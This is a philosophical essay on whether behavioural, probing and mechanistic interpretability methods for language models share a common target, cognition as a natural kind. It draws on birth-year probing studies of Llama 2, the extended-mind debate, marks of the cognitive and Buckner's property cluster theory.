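# Whether interpretability methods for neural networks study one natural kind, cognition

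## The question and the argument behind it

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. Some researchers test how a network behaves, some try to read information out of its internal activity, and others change that activity and see what happens to the output. They often describe their results in psychological terms, as discoveries about what a network knows or thinks. Philosophers of cognitive science disagree about whether cognition is one natural kind (roughly, a grouping that reflects structure in the world and not just a habit of speech) or a loose collection of different capacities. Both discussions bear on whether researchers who use these different methods are studying the same thing.

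### One birth year, three results

In 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a language model (a neural network that continues text). When a user asks it what year the philosopher Karl Popper was born, it outputs the correct year, 1902. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for that birth year inside the network.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which are set during training. It works in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. In a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network keeps a separate list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global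 Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, the list at first holds little more than the token's identity, and by the final layer one more calculation turns it into a prediction of the next token. In the version of Llama 2 that Heinzerling and Inui used, each list has 5,120 entries, so one can picture it as a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. A "direction" in that space is a fixed pattern of change across the entries.

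A researcher can print or overwrite any number in a neural network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that it is odd for a science to study a fully specified mathematical object and still need experiments to learn which variables matter in its computation.

Heinzerling and Inui asked the model for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people and recorded its activations at the last token of each name. They then fitted a regression that predicted the model's answer from those activations. Seven numbers computed from the 5,120 activations accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in the answers, and the same procedure failed when they shuffled the years among the names. Next they shifted the activations along one of the directions the regression had found and asked the Popper question again. A small shift changed the answer to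 1929, larger shifts changed it to 1957 and then 1968, and a shift the other way changed it to 1882. The answer did not change as smoothly along another direction, where it fell to 1619 before rising back to the nineteenth century.

Each of these results belongs to a family of methods. Behavioural methods draw conclusions about a network from its inputs and outputs alone. A probe, such as the regression on birth years, is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by what its internal parts do and how they interact. Their usual test is an intervention, in which they deliberately change an activation or component to see how the output changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, place the families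 along a line from correlation to causation. In their view, a probe by itself shows only that some information can be decoded from the activations. It becomes part of a mechanistic analysis when someone intervenes along the direction it has found.

It is natural to say that the model has Popper's birth year stored somewhere, and that the answer expresses the same stored year that the probe reads and the intervention rewrites. Researchers also talk this way about much larger subjects than birth years. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes measuring and intervening on a set of internal states as "a window into a model's thought processes".

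But decoding and intervention can give different results, even on birth years. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) returned to the task with a smaller Llama 2 model and 8,000 names. It compared an ordinary regression probe with a regularised one, which is penalised for large weights. On the data used to fit them, the ordinary probe decoded birth years much more accurately, with an error of 0.067 against 0.251. The researchers then copied the part of one person's activation that lay along the probe's direction into another person's activation, and checked whether the model's answer moved to the right decade. The error was 13.7 with the ordinary probe, exactly the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 with the regularised probe. The direction that decoded birth years best therefore had almost no influence on the model's answer.

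On Llama 2, a routine check would have caught the bad probe, because its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on names it had not seen, while the regularised probe's error stayed at about 0.28. The same check would not have helped on a small artificial network, where the ordinary probe predicted unseen cases very well but steering with it had no effect. A less obvious difference between the two studies is that Heinzerling and Inui trained their probe to predict the birth year the model gives, while Emneby and colleagues trained theirs to predict the person's real birth year. These are the same for Popper but differ for anyone whose birth year the model gets wrong, and in those cases "the birth year in the activations" covers two different properties.

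Other studies show similar gaps. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a probe could detect from the activations whether an arithmetic problem involved carrying a digit. But on 73 test problems, pushing the activations along the probe's direction did no more to produce the corresponding answer than pushing them in random directions. (The experimenters intervened at only one layer and one token, and caution that the carry information may still matter to the computation.) *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that a probe can recover, from models whose yes-or-no answers fail to express it, which of two events causes the other.

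These gaps don't prove that the methods have different targets, where a target is the property, state or process that a result is about. Two thermometers can disagree because one is broken, even though both are instruments for measuring temperature. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they share a target, since different properties often occur together. Shared terminology doesn't help much either. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that words such as "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" refer to different quantities in different papers. Deciding whether the methods have one target requires some idea of what sort of thing that target could be.

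### Natural kinds

A chemist who finds that one pure sample of copper melts at about 1,085 °C can expect the same of copper from another continent. Philosophers call a category projectible when it supports this sort of inference from examined cases to unexamined ones. The things in the trunk of a car, such as a spare tyre, an umbrella and a bag of oranges, don't form a projectible category. We can't infer anything about the umbrella from the fact that the tyre is made of rubber. All of these things are in the trunk and fit there, but that was the condition for listing them, so we learn nothing new from it. Not every property of copper projects, since the shape of one sample is no guide to the shape of the next, but copper is a natural kind because so many of its properties do.

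In *Cognitive Kinds*, Khalidi traces this way of thinking to two nineteenth-century philosophers, William Whewell and John Stuart Mill, who thought the purpose of scientific classification was to make general truths available. Khalidi adds that such classification works because causes connect the properties of a kind. On this view, a kind can be a loose cluster of properties without a strict definition. Natural kinds can also include things people make, such as synthetic chemicals. Khalidi allows that they can include artificially intelligent systems too, so the fact that people built neural networks is not enough reason to dismiss the question about them.

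Interpretability researchers depend as much as chemists do on projection, which means inferring from a few samples to the rest of a category. Heinzerling and Inui found their directions in every model they examined, and suggested that such directions may emerge consistently whenever language models learn from text. That inference is good only if language models are more like samples of copper than like the assorted contents of a trunk.

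### Three claims about cognition

The question whether cognition is a natural kind is easy to confuse with two others. Here are the claims at issue:

- Cognition is one kind.
- There are kinds within cognition.
- Neural networks have cognition at all.

There could be natural kinds within cognition even if cognition is not itself a natural kind. The word "jade", for example, covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in chemistry and structure. Each is a mineral kind, though jade as a whole is not. Some philosophers similarly doubt that memory is a single kind but think that memory for events and memory for facts may each be one. Khalidi also takes up particular cognitive categories one at a time and declines to draw the limits of the cognitive in detail.

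Whether networks have cognition at all is a different dispute. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call its two sides inflationists, who hold that at least some everyday psychological descriptions of language models are warranted, and deflationists, who hold that all of them are misplaced. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so the two debates are connected. They are still separate, because cognition could be a single kind found only in animals, or a mixed collection of capacities, a few of which Llama 2 has.

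### The argument

The philosophical doubts about cognition, combined with the practice of interpretability, lead to an argument that its methods have no common subject.

1. Methods share a target only if their results are about the same property or process.
2. The only candidate broad enough to cover behavioural methods, probes and mechanistic interpretability is cognition.
3. Cognition can be a common target only if it is a natural kind.
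4. Cognition is not a natural kind.

Therefore the three families of method have no common target.

No author seems to state this whole argument, which combines work on kinds in cognitive science with work on what interpretability methods reveal. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) come closest to joining the two in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts, and they think the usual contrast between behavioural and mechanistic approaches is misleading. But their conclusion is much more favourable to the methods than this argument's, since they hold that several descriptions of one network can be legitimate, each for a different purpose.

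The conclusion follows from premises 2, 3 and 4 alone. Premise 1 specifies what sharing a target requires, which rules out the trivial reply that all three methods study Llama 2. Scales and an eye chart can both be used to examine the same patient, but they measure different things. Premise 1 may be too strict, however. A cardiologist uses a stethoscope, which picks up sound, and an electrocardiogram, which picks up voltage, to study the same heartbeat. If "process" is broad enough to include the heartbeat, premise 1 avoids this objection but is easy to satisfy. On a narrower reading it is false, because methods can share a target by supplying evidence about different parts of one mechanism. Williams and colleagues give behavioural evidence this role, since the pattern in which a system breaks down can help show which mechanism produces its behaviour.

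Premise 2 fails if another candidate is broad enough, and two are already under discussion. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe the field as moving from explaining behaviour to interpreting representations and algorithms. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses because it carries that information, and that can be wrong. Representation looks promising in the Popper case, since an internal state standing for 1902 might be what the answer depends on, what the probe decodes and what the intervention alters. It is less clear whether this generalises. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), treats the study of representations as one branch of mechanistic interpretability, and separates behavioural interpretability from both.

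Premise 3 is plausible if "cognition" is only a label for a mixed collection, like "things in the trunk". A behavioural test and a probe would then both be about cognition only in the sense that weighing a tyre and peeling an orange are both ways of investigating the trunk, and neither investigator would learn anything from the other. But a target can be a particular thing instead of a kind of thing. Volcanologists combine readings from seismographs and gas sensors at a single volcano without first deciding whether volcanoes form a natural kind. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly advocate coordinating discovery strategies from the life sciences to uncover how a complex AI system is functionally organised. If the shared target is the organisation of one network, premise 3 is false, though findings about that network would need further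 justification before anyone applied them to another.

Premise 4 has direct opponents. Cameron Buckner holds that cognition is a natural kind, and Fettahoğlu (2024) defends his view with a theory that natural kinds are "real patterns", which are regularities that allow prediction and can be described more briefly than by listing every instance. On her view, crow and ape cognition can belong to one kind even though they evolved separately. An interpretability researcher who wanted to use this defence would also have to show that what goes on in a network belongs to the same pattern, and that the question about Popper, the probe and the intervention all provide evidence about it.

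## Definitions of cognition and what they say about neural networks

In philosophy, a mark of the cognitive is a set of conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for a process to be cognitive. Such a mark would make it easier to decide whether a neural network has cognition, as crows and apes do. Several philosophers went looking for one because of a dispute over whether a notebook can be part of its owner's mind.

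### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagined two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, first looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so the address written in it is one of his beliefs. They relied on the principle that if we would call a process cognitive inside the head, we should also call it cognitive outside the head, which would apply to a phone as well as a notebook.

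In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) accepted the principle, agreeing that the skull is not an important boundary in itself, but rejected the conclusion. The principle can't be applied until someone says what makes a process cognitive, and they complained that Clark and Chalmers had not. Being connected to a thinker can't be enough to make a process cognitive. When the metal strip in a thermostat expands, the expansion is confined to the strip, even though the strip is connected to a heater that warms the whole room.

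Adams and Aizawa also doubted that people and their tools form a group worth studying as one. Human memory has regularities, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list, but they saw little chance of finding regularities that cover people using photo albums, address books and strings tied round their fingers. This is a claim about projectibility, and they raised an objection to it themselves. Physicists group pendulums, hydrogen molecules and binary stars together as oscillators, although their mechanisms have nothing in common. Adams and Aizawa replied that tool use is too varied to produce a science of that sort. Their prediction is only about people with tools, so it leaves open whether some regularities cover both people and neural networks.

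### Content that nobody assigned

Adams and Aizawa proposed two necessary conditions for cognition. The first is that a cognitive process must involve non-derived content. The printed word "cat" is about cats because English speakers use it that way, so its content derives from them. A thought that the cat is on the mat doesn't depend on anyone's agreement to be about a cat. Otto's notes have only derived content, so on this view they are not beliefs.

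The second condition is that the process must belong to the right causal kind. Scientists often regroup things once they understand the causes. Francis Bacon's list of hot things included sunlight, damp hay, horse dung and vinegar that burns the skin, but they turned out to have no common cause. If cognition is also a grouping by cause, two systems could behave alike even though only one is cognitive.

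Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, gave the best-known example of such a pair. He imagined a machine that stores every conversation two parties could type in an hour in which the second party sounds like a sensible person. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. No physical device could store all these conversations, but the machine would pass for a person. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system processes information as well as on what it does. Adams and Aizawa agree that the lookup table is not cognitive. They point out that, unlike a person, it might take the same time to answer any sentence. They say something similar about the chess computers of their day, which examined millions or billions of moves, while a grandmaster seems to consider very few.

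Adams and Aizawa hold that even a computer running the same program as the brain would lack cognition unless its states had non-derived content.

Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, objects that the distinction between derived and non-derived content is unimportant for cognition. Adams and Aizawa concede that the two kinds of content differ only in how a state came to have them. Menary adds that some empirical research ignores the distinction. If psychologists can work without asking where a representation's content came from, it is hard to see why its origin should decide what counts as cognition.

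Adams and Aizawa had already answered a related worry, that the psychology of language can treat parsing as a purely formal process. When people hear "The horse raced past the barn fell", most parse it one way and have to revise at the last word. This looks like forming a hypothesis and giving it up, and a hypothesis has to mean something. In their view, psychologists need non-derived content, even if they can leave the theory of it to philosophers. The example does show that the science needs states with content, but not that it needs to know where the content came from, which was the issue Menary raised.

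In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa say that cognitive states need not consist entirely of non-derived content. Andy Clark has accused them of being both too demanding and too lenient about how much of it a process needs. The leniency matters because when Otto reads his notebook, the whole process includes brain states that do have non-derived content, so the first condition alone may not exclude the notebook. Excluding it then depends more on the second condition, where Adams and Aizawa admit that they have little to offer. They compare cognitive science to planetary theory before Newton. Their conditions can exclude a process but can't establish that anything is cognitive.

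### A process that belongs to someone

Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, approached the problem from the other side and looked for conditions that would be enough. A process is cognitive, on his account, if it meets these four:

1. It involves information processing, which means manipulating and transforming structures that carry information.
2. The proper function of this processing is to make information available, to the subject or to further processing, that was not available before.
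3. It does this by producing a representational state in the subject.
4. The process belongs to the subject of that state.

In the weaker of two senses Rowlands mentions, a structure carries information about something if the structure's presence makes that thing more probable. A thing's proper function is what its history has made it for, even if it fails to perform that function. Rowlands requires the representational state to have non-derived content, mainly so that Adams and Aizawa can't accuse him of begging the question. Although he states his conditions with "if and only if", he says he is defending them only as sufficient and suspects that not all of them are necessary.

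Rowlands draws conditions 1 to 3 from David Marr's theory of vision, in which the visual system turns the image on the retina into a sketch of edges and textures, then into a fuller sketch of regions and boundaries, and so on. Each step transforms one information-bearing structure into another and makes new information available. He argues that Peruvian officials who kept records in knotted cords met the same conditions when they tied and read the knots.

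A telescope also meets Rowlands's first three conditions. It transforms one mirror image into another, its function is to make information available, and together with processes in the observer it produces a perception of Saturn's rings. A pocket calculator meets them in the same way when someone reads the result. Only condition 4, that the process must belong to a subject, excludes these devices, and Rowlands says he can't explain in a single paper what such belonging consists in.

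This is a serious weakness, because the condition that excludes the calculator is the only one he does not take from Marr. He supports it with the intuition that every cognitive process has an owner. It is unclear what a vision scientist would do differently after accepting the condition.

Rowlands replies that his opponents need an account of ownership as much as he does, because a process's location inside someone's body doesn't settle whose process it is. If surgeons rerouted your digestive tract through another person's body and back, the digestion would still be yours, because it would break down your food and supply your body with energy. He suggests that ownership of a cognitive process likewise depends on how the process fits into the rest of a psychological life, and he suspects that this ultimately means a conscious life. The digestion example convincingly shows that everyone needs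 an account of ownership, but it explains ownership for an organism whose other processes we can already identify. It is not clear what would count as the rest of a neural network's psychological life.

### Symbols

An older proposal does not require cognitive processes to have an owner, and it needs no theory of where their content comes from. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon hypothesized that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for intelligent action. They meant this as an empirical claim about intelligence, so using it as a definition of cognition goes beyond what they claimed.

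Newell and Simon define symbols as physical patterns that can combine into larger structures called expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. A system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process. Their full definition of a physical symbol system also requires processes that create and modify expressions and are general enough to make the system a universal computer, one that can run any program given enough memory.

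The difficulty is deciding what counts as a symbol. If any signal counts, including the 0s and 1s in a computer's memory, the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that intelligence can run on a digital machine. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau made this objection, according to the encyclopaedia article *Physical symbol system*. If only discrete, recombinable, word-like items count, the hypothesis is informative but may leave out neural networks, whose activations are long lists of continuously varying numbers. A defender can reply that the two relations determine which signals count, since most signals don't designate anything that the system acts on. This helps exclude stray voltages, but it doesn't settle whether a direction in a network's activations is a symbol, because such a direction can affect behaviour without being a component that the network assembles into expressions.

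### A definition with adjustable terms

Akagi (2021), in *Cognition as the sensitive management of an agent’s behavior*, has a different aim from the others. He wants to describe what cognitive scientists disagree about when they disagree about cognition, and to leave the disagreement where it is. A process is cognitive, on his analysis, if and only if it is part of a mechanism that belongs to an agent, is sensitive to the agent's circumstances, and manages the agent's behaviour. "Mechanism" here covers almost anything that a good explanation in cognitive science might describe. He gives each of the other terms three sample readings:

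- **Belonging to an agent:** the mechanism is part of an organism's body; or it regularly and reliably promotes an organism's goals; or it does so for any system to which we can attribute goals.
- **Sensitivity:** the mechanism represents the circumstances with non-derived content; or it represents them in any way; or it merely functions to transform information about them.
- **Behaviour:** the word covers only visible movements of the body; or these and tropisms, such as a plant's turning towards light; or these and taxes, such as a bacterium's swimming along a magnetic field.

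Every combination of readings counts recognising a face as cognition and excludes a rock warming in the sun, but whether contested cases count depends on the combination. For example, the strict reading of "belonging" excludes Otto's notebook because it is not part of his body, while the second reading includes it because it helps him reach the museum.

A definition like this can be too accommodating. Akagi warns that if we can only find out how people read a term by watching what they call cognitive, the term is a free parameter that anyone can adjust to fit. His readings of "behaviour" come close to that. He says he designed them to mirror common judgements, not to justify them, because so few scientists have said what they mean by the word. He replies that the analysis then succeeds by showing that people who argue about plants and microbes should spend more time on what behaviour is.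 Gough (2023), in *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive*, supports the general approach. He argues that precise definitions which take sides hinder the purposes of characterising cognition, such as summarising a field and helping its disciplines work together. He also notes that people who define cognition as sensorimotor control and people who define it as counterfactual reasoning can agree that both capacities exist.

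Even if Akagi succeeded, that would be of limited use in deciding whether cognition is a natural kind. We can accurately describe how experts apply a word without knowing whether findings about some of the things it covers are likely to hold for the rest.

### Four cases

The pocket calculator and the lookup table are already on the scene. For the plant, take *Lavatera cretica*, a mallow that turns its leaves at night towards the place where the sun will rise, and goes on doing so for several days without sunlight to track. Lee, in *What is cognitive about ‘plant cognition’?*, reviews this and other evidence. *Mimosa* plants that experimenters dropped repeatedly from 15 centimetres stopped folding their leaves in response. A Venus flytrap stores an electrical charge for up to twenty seconds after something touches one of its trigger hairs, and closes if there is a second touch in time. (Evidence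 that pea plants learn by association is weaker, since other researchers have had trouble replicating it.)

The language model is a current conversational model that can run programs or search the web when engineers connect it to tools for doing so. None of the four definitions was written with such a system in mind, so most of the verdicts in the last column come from applying the definitions' conditions, not from their authors.

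| Definition | Pocket calculator | Plant | Lookup table | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and Aizawa | No: derived content only | No, unless it has non-derived representations | No: wrong kind of process | Open: both conditions are in doubt |
| Rowlands | No: no owner | Open: representation and ownership | No, if it has no owner | Open: ownership |
| Newell and Simon | No: not a universal system | No: no known symbols that form expressions | No: it creates and modifies no expressions | Plausibly yes for its text; open for its activations |
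| Akagi | Only as part of its user, on a loose reading of "belonging" | Yes, if sensitivity needs no representation and tropisms are behaviour | Only if it has goals and printing text is behaviour | As part of its user, on a loose reading of "belonging"; in its own right, only if it has goals and producing text is behaviour |

On some accounts, a calculator's processing could be part of its user's cognition without making the calculator a thinker. Gertler, discussing Clark and Chalmers, observes that their argument would make a calculator part of someone's cognitive processing if she kept it clipped to her and used it consistently. It would also count on Akagi's looser readings, because it promotes her goals, represents the bill she has to pay, and affects how much she pays. Rowlands might agree if she had integrated the calculator thoroughly enough into her psychological life.

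Whether plants count as cognitive depends mostly on whether cognition requires representation. Lee describes a stalemate between critics such as Fred Adams, who say that plant "learning" is not learning in the human sense because the underlying process is different, and others who reject the demand for representation. He recommends asking instead which capacities and mechanisms plants share with animals, and to what degree, and one could ask the same about neural networks.

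Block's lookup table is a problem for Rowlands's definition. The table takes in information-bearing text, and its function is to give users an answer they didn't have, so it seems to pass conditions 1 to 3 in the same way as the calculator. Those conditions don't distinguish retrieving a stored answer from working one out. If the table belonged to a subject, in whatever sense condition 4 requires, its retrieval would count as cognitive under Rowlands's definition, which anyone who accepts Block's conclusion should find hard to believe.

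A language model can't be a lookup table of Block's kind, because it has far too few parameters to store every sensible conversation. That removes one reason for Adams and Aizawa to deny that it is cognitive, but doesn't show that it is. Their other condition is non-derived content. The words the model reads and writes don't meet it, because they have their meanings by convention, like Otto's notes, but its activations may meet it, because nobody assigned meanings to them. On Fred Dretske's theory, a state represents something if it has the function, within the system, of indicating that thing, and training might well confer such a function. On John Searle's theory, content is a causal property of things like brains, so a network running on computer chips would probably have none. Adams and Aizawa list both theories as accounts of non-derived content and don't choose between them.

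Newell and Simon's account applies better to the text itself, because a model can write out a plan in words and then carry it out step by step, which fits their definition of interpretation. Akagi's analysis is harder to apply to a model that only produces text than to a robot, because all three of his sample readings of "behaviour" involve movement or growth, and such a model doesn't move. He presents these readings as a selection, so one could add another that covers text, but would have to argue for it.

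### What a method would have to find

Suppose a researcher wanted to show that a network met one of these definitions. Non-derived content would be the hardest thing to demonstrate on some theories of it. Ruth Millikan's theory makes content depend on a history of selection. Imagine a trained network and a second one whose numbers happen, by an enormous coincidence, to be exactly the same although nobody trained it. Every behavioural test, probe and intervention would give identical results on both, yet on a theory like Millikan's only the trained network would have content. A method that examines only the finished network therefore can't detect the difference. Researchers often have the training data and copies of the network saved during training, so they could investigate the history too, but they would be relying on evidence that probes and interventions on the finished network don't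 provide. Other theories are kinder to existing methods. Jerry Fodor's depends on lawful connections between things in the world and the symbols for them, and varying a network's inputs gives some evidence about those. (There are also separate tests for whether a network's states are representations at all.)

Adams and Aizawa's demand for the right kind of process raises a different problem, because they don't say which processes count. Mechanistic interpretability can describe how a network reaches an answer, and in favourable cases it might show that the network computes the answer rather than retrieving it as a lookup table would. But there is nothing definite to compare that description with. Showing that a network and a person follow the same steps would not satisfy Adams and Aizawa, who note that melting and evaporation also correspond step by step but are different processes.

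It is easier to test whether a network uses symbols. If a pattern of activation is a symbol, it should make the same contribution when an intervention moves it from one context to another. The birth-year experiments of Emneby and colleagues came close to this test. Copying activations along the regularised probe's direction roughly halved the error, which suggests that the pattern carries over only partly. Showing that a network builds such patterns into expressions and then interprets them would require much more evidence.

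Two of Akagi's conditions correspond fairly closely to what interpretability researchers already measure. A probe can show that a network's state varies with some circumstance (sensitivity), and an intervention can show that the output depends on that state (management). Both tests are necessary because a direction can have sensitivity without management. The ordinary probe, for example, found a direction that tracked birth years but barely affected the answers.

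Neither kind of evidence helps identify the owner of a network's processes. The owner might be the trained network, a single conversation with it, the network together with its tools, or the person using it, and the same activations occur in all of these. Rowlands's comparison with digestion suggests looking at how a process fits with everything else its owner does. For a language model, that would mean studying its tools, its users and the records it keeps between conversations, after deciding which of them belong to the system.

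## Cognition as a cluster of properties

Biologists work without necessary and sufficient conditions for most of the categories they study. A tiger born without stripes or missing a leg is still a tiger. The philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds suits such cases, and it offers a way to argue that cognition is a natural kind without first finding a mark of the cognitive.

On Boyd's account, the members of a kind tend to share a cluster of properties, although any one member may lack some of them. One or more causal mechanisms explain why the properties occur together. In a biological species, these mechanisms include interbreeding within the group and reproductive isolation from other groups. Boyd called such mechanisms homeostatic, by analogy with the processes that keep an animal's temperature steady, so philosophers call his kinds homeostatic property clusters.

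The mechanism is there to rule out coincidence. If a fair roulette wheel lands on red fifty times in a row, we have no reason to expect red on the next spin, because the spins are independent. But after seeing fifty tigers eat meat, we can reasonably expect the next tiger to eat meat too, because the same causes gave all of them their teeth and digestion.

### Eight forms of flexibility

In *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition* (2015), Buckner applied Boyd's account to cognition. He took the properties in his cluster from comparative psychologists, who study animals and regularly have to decide whether one of them solved a problem through cognition or through something simpler, such as a reflex or a learned association. Nearly all their tests look for flexible behaviour. Buckner distinguishes eight forms of flexibility, which he attributes to the way cognitive processes represent the world:

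1. Context-sensitivity means responding differently to the same cue in different circumstances. Cheney and Seyfarth played recorded alarm calls to vervet monkeys through hidden loudspeakers. On hearing the call for an eagle, monkeys in the treetops ran out of the tree, while monkeys in the bushes took deeper cover.
2. Speed matters on new problems. Harlow gave monkeys a long series of choices between two objects, with new objects in each problem. The monkeys gradually learned to use the first trial of a problem to work out the answer to the rest.
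3. Class formation means sorting things into members and non-members instead of by overall resemblance. When Watanabe trained pigeons on many triangles, their responses dropped sharply for shapes that weren't triangles. Pigeons that had seen only one triangle responded less and less as shapes grew less like it.
4. Higher-order learning concerns relations between stimuli. Cook taught pigeons to tell six identical icons from a set with an odd one out, and they could still do it with icons they had never seen.
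5. Multi-modality means combining different senses. Proops and colleagues led a familiar horse out of another horse's sight and then played a call from where it had gone. The remaining horse looked sooner and for longer if the call belonged to a different horse.
6. Inhibition means stopping a learned response when it no longer works. In a reversal test, an animal learns which of two options brings a reward, and the experimenter then swaps them.
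7. Monotonic integration means arranging things along a single scale. An animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then has to choose between B and D. Both have brought rewards equally often, so a preference for B suggests that the animal has put the items in order.
8. Expectation can show up as surprise. Bird and Emery found that rooks looked longer at pictures of a container floating above a platform than at pictures of one resting on it.

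A cognitive process need not have all eight properties, but one or two are not enough. Animals can learn very quickly to avoid a taste that preceded nausea, for example, but Buckner doesn't count this as cognition, because it works for only a narrow range of cues and the animal can't readily suppress it.

Buckner wants to avoid defining cognition by behaviour alone, which would let in Block's lookup table. He also avoids defining it by a style of model, such as rules or Bayesian networks, since these formats are general enough to describe almost any inference. His alternative is a procedure:

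1. Collect the behaviours that researchers want to explain as results of cognition.
2. Infer a minimal set of capacities that would allow a system to produce them.
3. Check whether agents that have some of these capacities tend to have the others.
4. If they do, look for a mechanism that produces the capacities and explains why they go together.
5. Revise the list in light of the mechanism, for example by dropping a capacity that turns out to have a separate cause, and then use the better list to improve the account of the mechanism.

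Cognition is whatever this procedure would eventually identify. The list of eight forms of flexibility is therefore provisional, and psychologists could discover that one of their standard tests doesn't detect cognition.

### When an association is more than an association

Comparative psychologists have traditionally treated association and cognition as rival explanations, and preferred association whenever it was sufficient. Buckner developed his theory partly because that contrast was breaking down, for reasons that backward blocking illustrates.

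In backward blocking, a rat repeatedly sees a light and hears a tone together, followed by food, and then sees the light alone, again followed by food. When the experimenter later plays the tone alone, the rat responds to it less than it would have without the second stage. The rat seems to have worked out that the light caused the food all along. Older associative models could not produce this result because they changed the strength of a cue's association only when that cue was present, and the tone was absent during the second stage.

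Later associative models could produce retrospective revaluation, a change in the response to one cue after training with another, by using the earlier pairing of the light and the tone. Supporters of the cognitive explanation then pointed to a harder version with a third cue, a buzzer. Food follows the light and buzzer together, and the buzzer and tone together, but not the tone alone. This makes the buzzer the likely cause of the food and the light a less likely one, although the light and the tone never appeared together. The extended comparator hypothesis of Denniston and colleagues, an associative model, reproduced this too. In this model, the animal learns simple associations but compares many of them when it responds, including associations between absent cues.

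Buckner argues that the extended comparator model doesn't show that the rat was only associating, because a cognitive process can be built out of associations, just as a computer can be built out of switches. The model shows one way to pass one test. The important question is whether the animal's own mechanism could pass the others, and the model's comparisons between relations are the sort of processing that might let it. He makes the same point about a model of transitive choice that Frank and colleagues offered as an associative alternative to reasoning. Their model relies on combined representations of several stimuli, so an animal that worked this way should have other forms of flexibility.

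The argument carries over to language models. That a network learned statistical associations between tokens doesn't settle whether its processing is cognitive.

### Do the eight go together?

Buckner admits that there is little direct evidence that these properties cluster, since most research groups specialise in one or two tests. His best evidence is a review by Lefebvre and Sol, which found that tool use, innovation, imitation, speed of learning and reversal learning correlate across many species of birds and mammals. He adds that negative correlations seem rare, although one would expect some if separate abilities competed for the same biological resources.

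That list only partly overlaps with Buckner's. It includes speed and inhibition but not, for instance, class formation or the combining of senses. The correlations are also between abilities of species, whereas Buckner's kind is a kind of process. A species could be good at two things because it has two separate processes that each work well. He recognises this gap and suggests two mechanisms that might fill it.

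The first is the medial temporal lobes, a set of structures deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus. Eichenbaum and Cohen argued that many brain regions can learn single associations but that these lobes specialise in relations among stimuli. Damage to them impairs several of the capacities on Buckner's list. Birds have a corresponding structure, and researchers have described parts of the octopus and bee brains as having similar wiring. One difficulty is that the patient H.M. still enjoyed crosswords and conversation despite severe damage to these lobes. Buckner replies that the lobes may be needed to form flexible representations, which other parts of the brain can later use without them. Consistent with this, H.M. struggled to acquire new cognitive skills.

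Buckner's second suggestion is that many networks across the brain could share an abstract pattern of connections, perhaps with more hubs linking distant areas. Neuroscientists who doubt that mental capacities have fixed locations may prefer this view. There is some evidence for it, since the size of the hippocampus predicts only 11.5 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability, much less than measures that include the whole cortex. However, a network can have more or fewer hubs, so the pattern may come in degrees, without a clear boundary between cognitive and non-cognitive processes. Buckner thinks the two suggestions may be compatible, if only the networks that the medial temporal lobes help to set up have the right connections.

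Buckner compares cognition to metal, a broad kind that includes narrower kinds such as gold and iron. Metals have different nuclei but similar arrangements of outer electrons, which explains why they conduct electricity and tend to be shiny and ductile. The same theory helps explain exceptions such as mercury, which is liquid at room temperature. The comparison illustrates well what a successful theory of cognition would look like, although Buckner has only candidates for the shared mechanism, which chemists already know in the case of metals.

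### Testing the theory on a transformer

Llama 2 and most other current language models are transformers. In a transformer, a process called attention updates each token's list of numbers with information from other tokens, in proportions that the network computes separately for each input. Buckner published his theory two years before the first transformer, so he didn't design it with transformers in mind.

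Most of his tests are easy to adapt to text. One can invent five objects, state which of each neighbouring pair is heavier, and ask whether the second is heavier than the fourth. To test inhibition, one can reverse a rule halfway through a conversation. Surprise is easier to measure in a language model than in a rook, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tests of combining senses apply only to models that also take images or sound. Current models would probably pass most of these tests, although some may have been trained on descriptions of the originals.

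A transformer that passes all of these tests still isn't cognitive if the mechanism in Buckner's theory has to be the medial temporal lobes, or some pattern found only in living tissue. But Buckner denies that there is anything magic about brains, and allows for artificial agents whose representations are flexible in the right ways. He finds that cognitive processes all quickly and efficiently encode relations among stimuli to predict what will happen. A transformer's attention mechanism seems to fit that description. The description also gives a reason to exclude Block's lookup table, which encodes no relations between its inputs.

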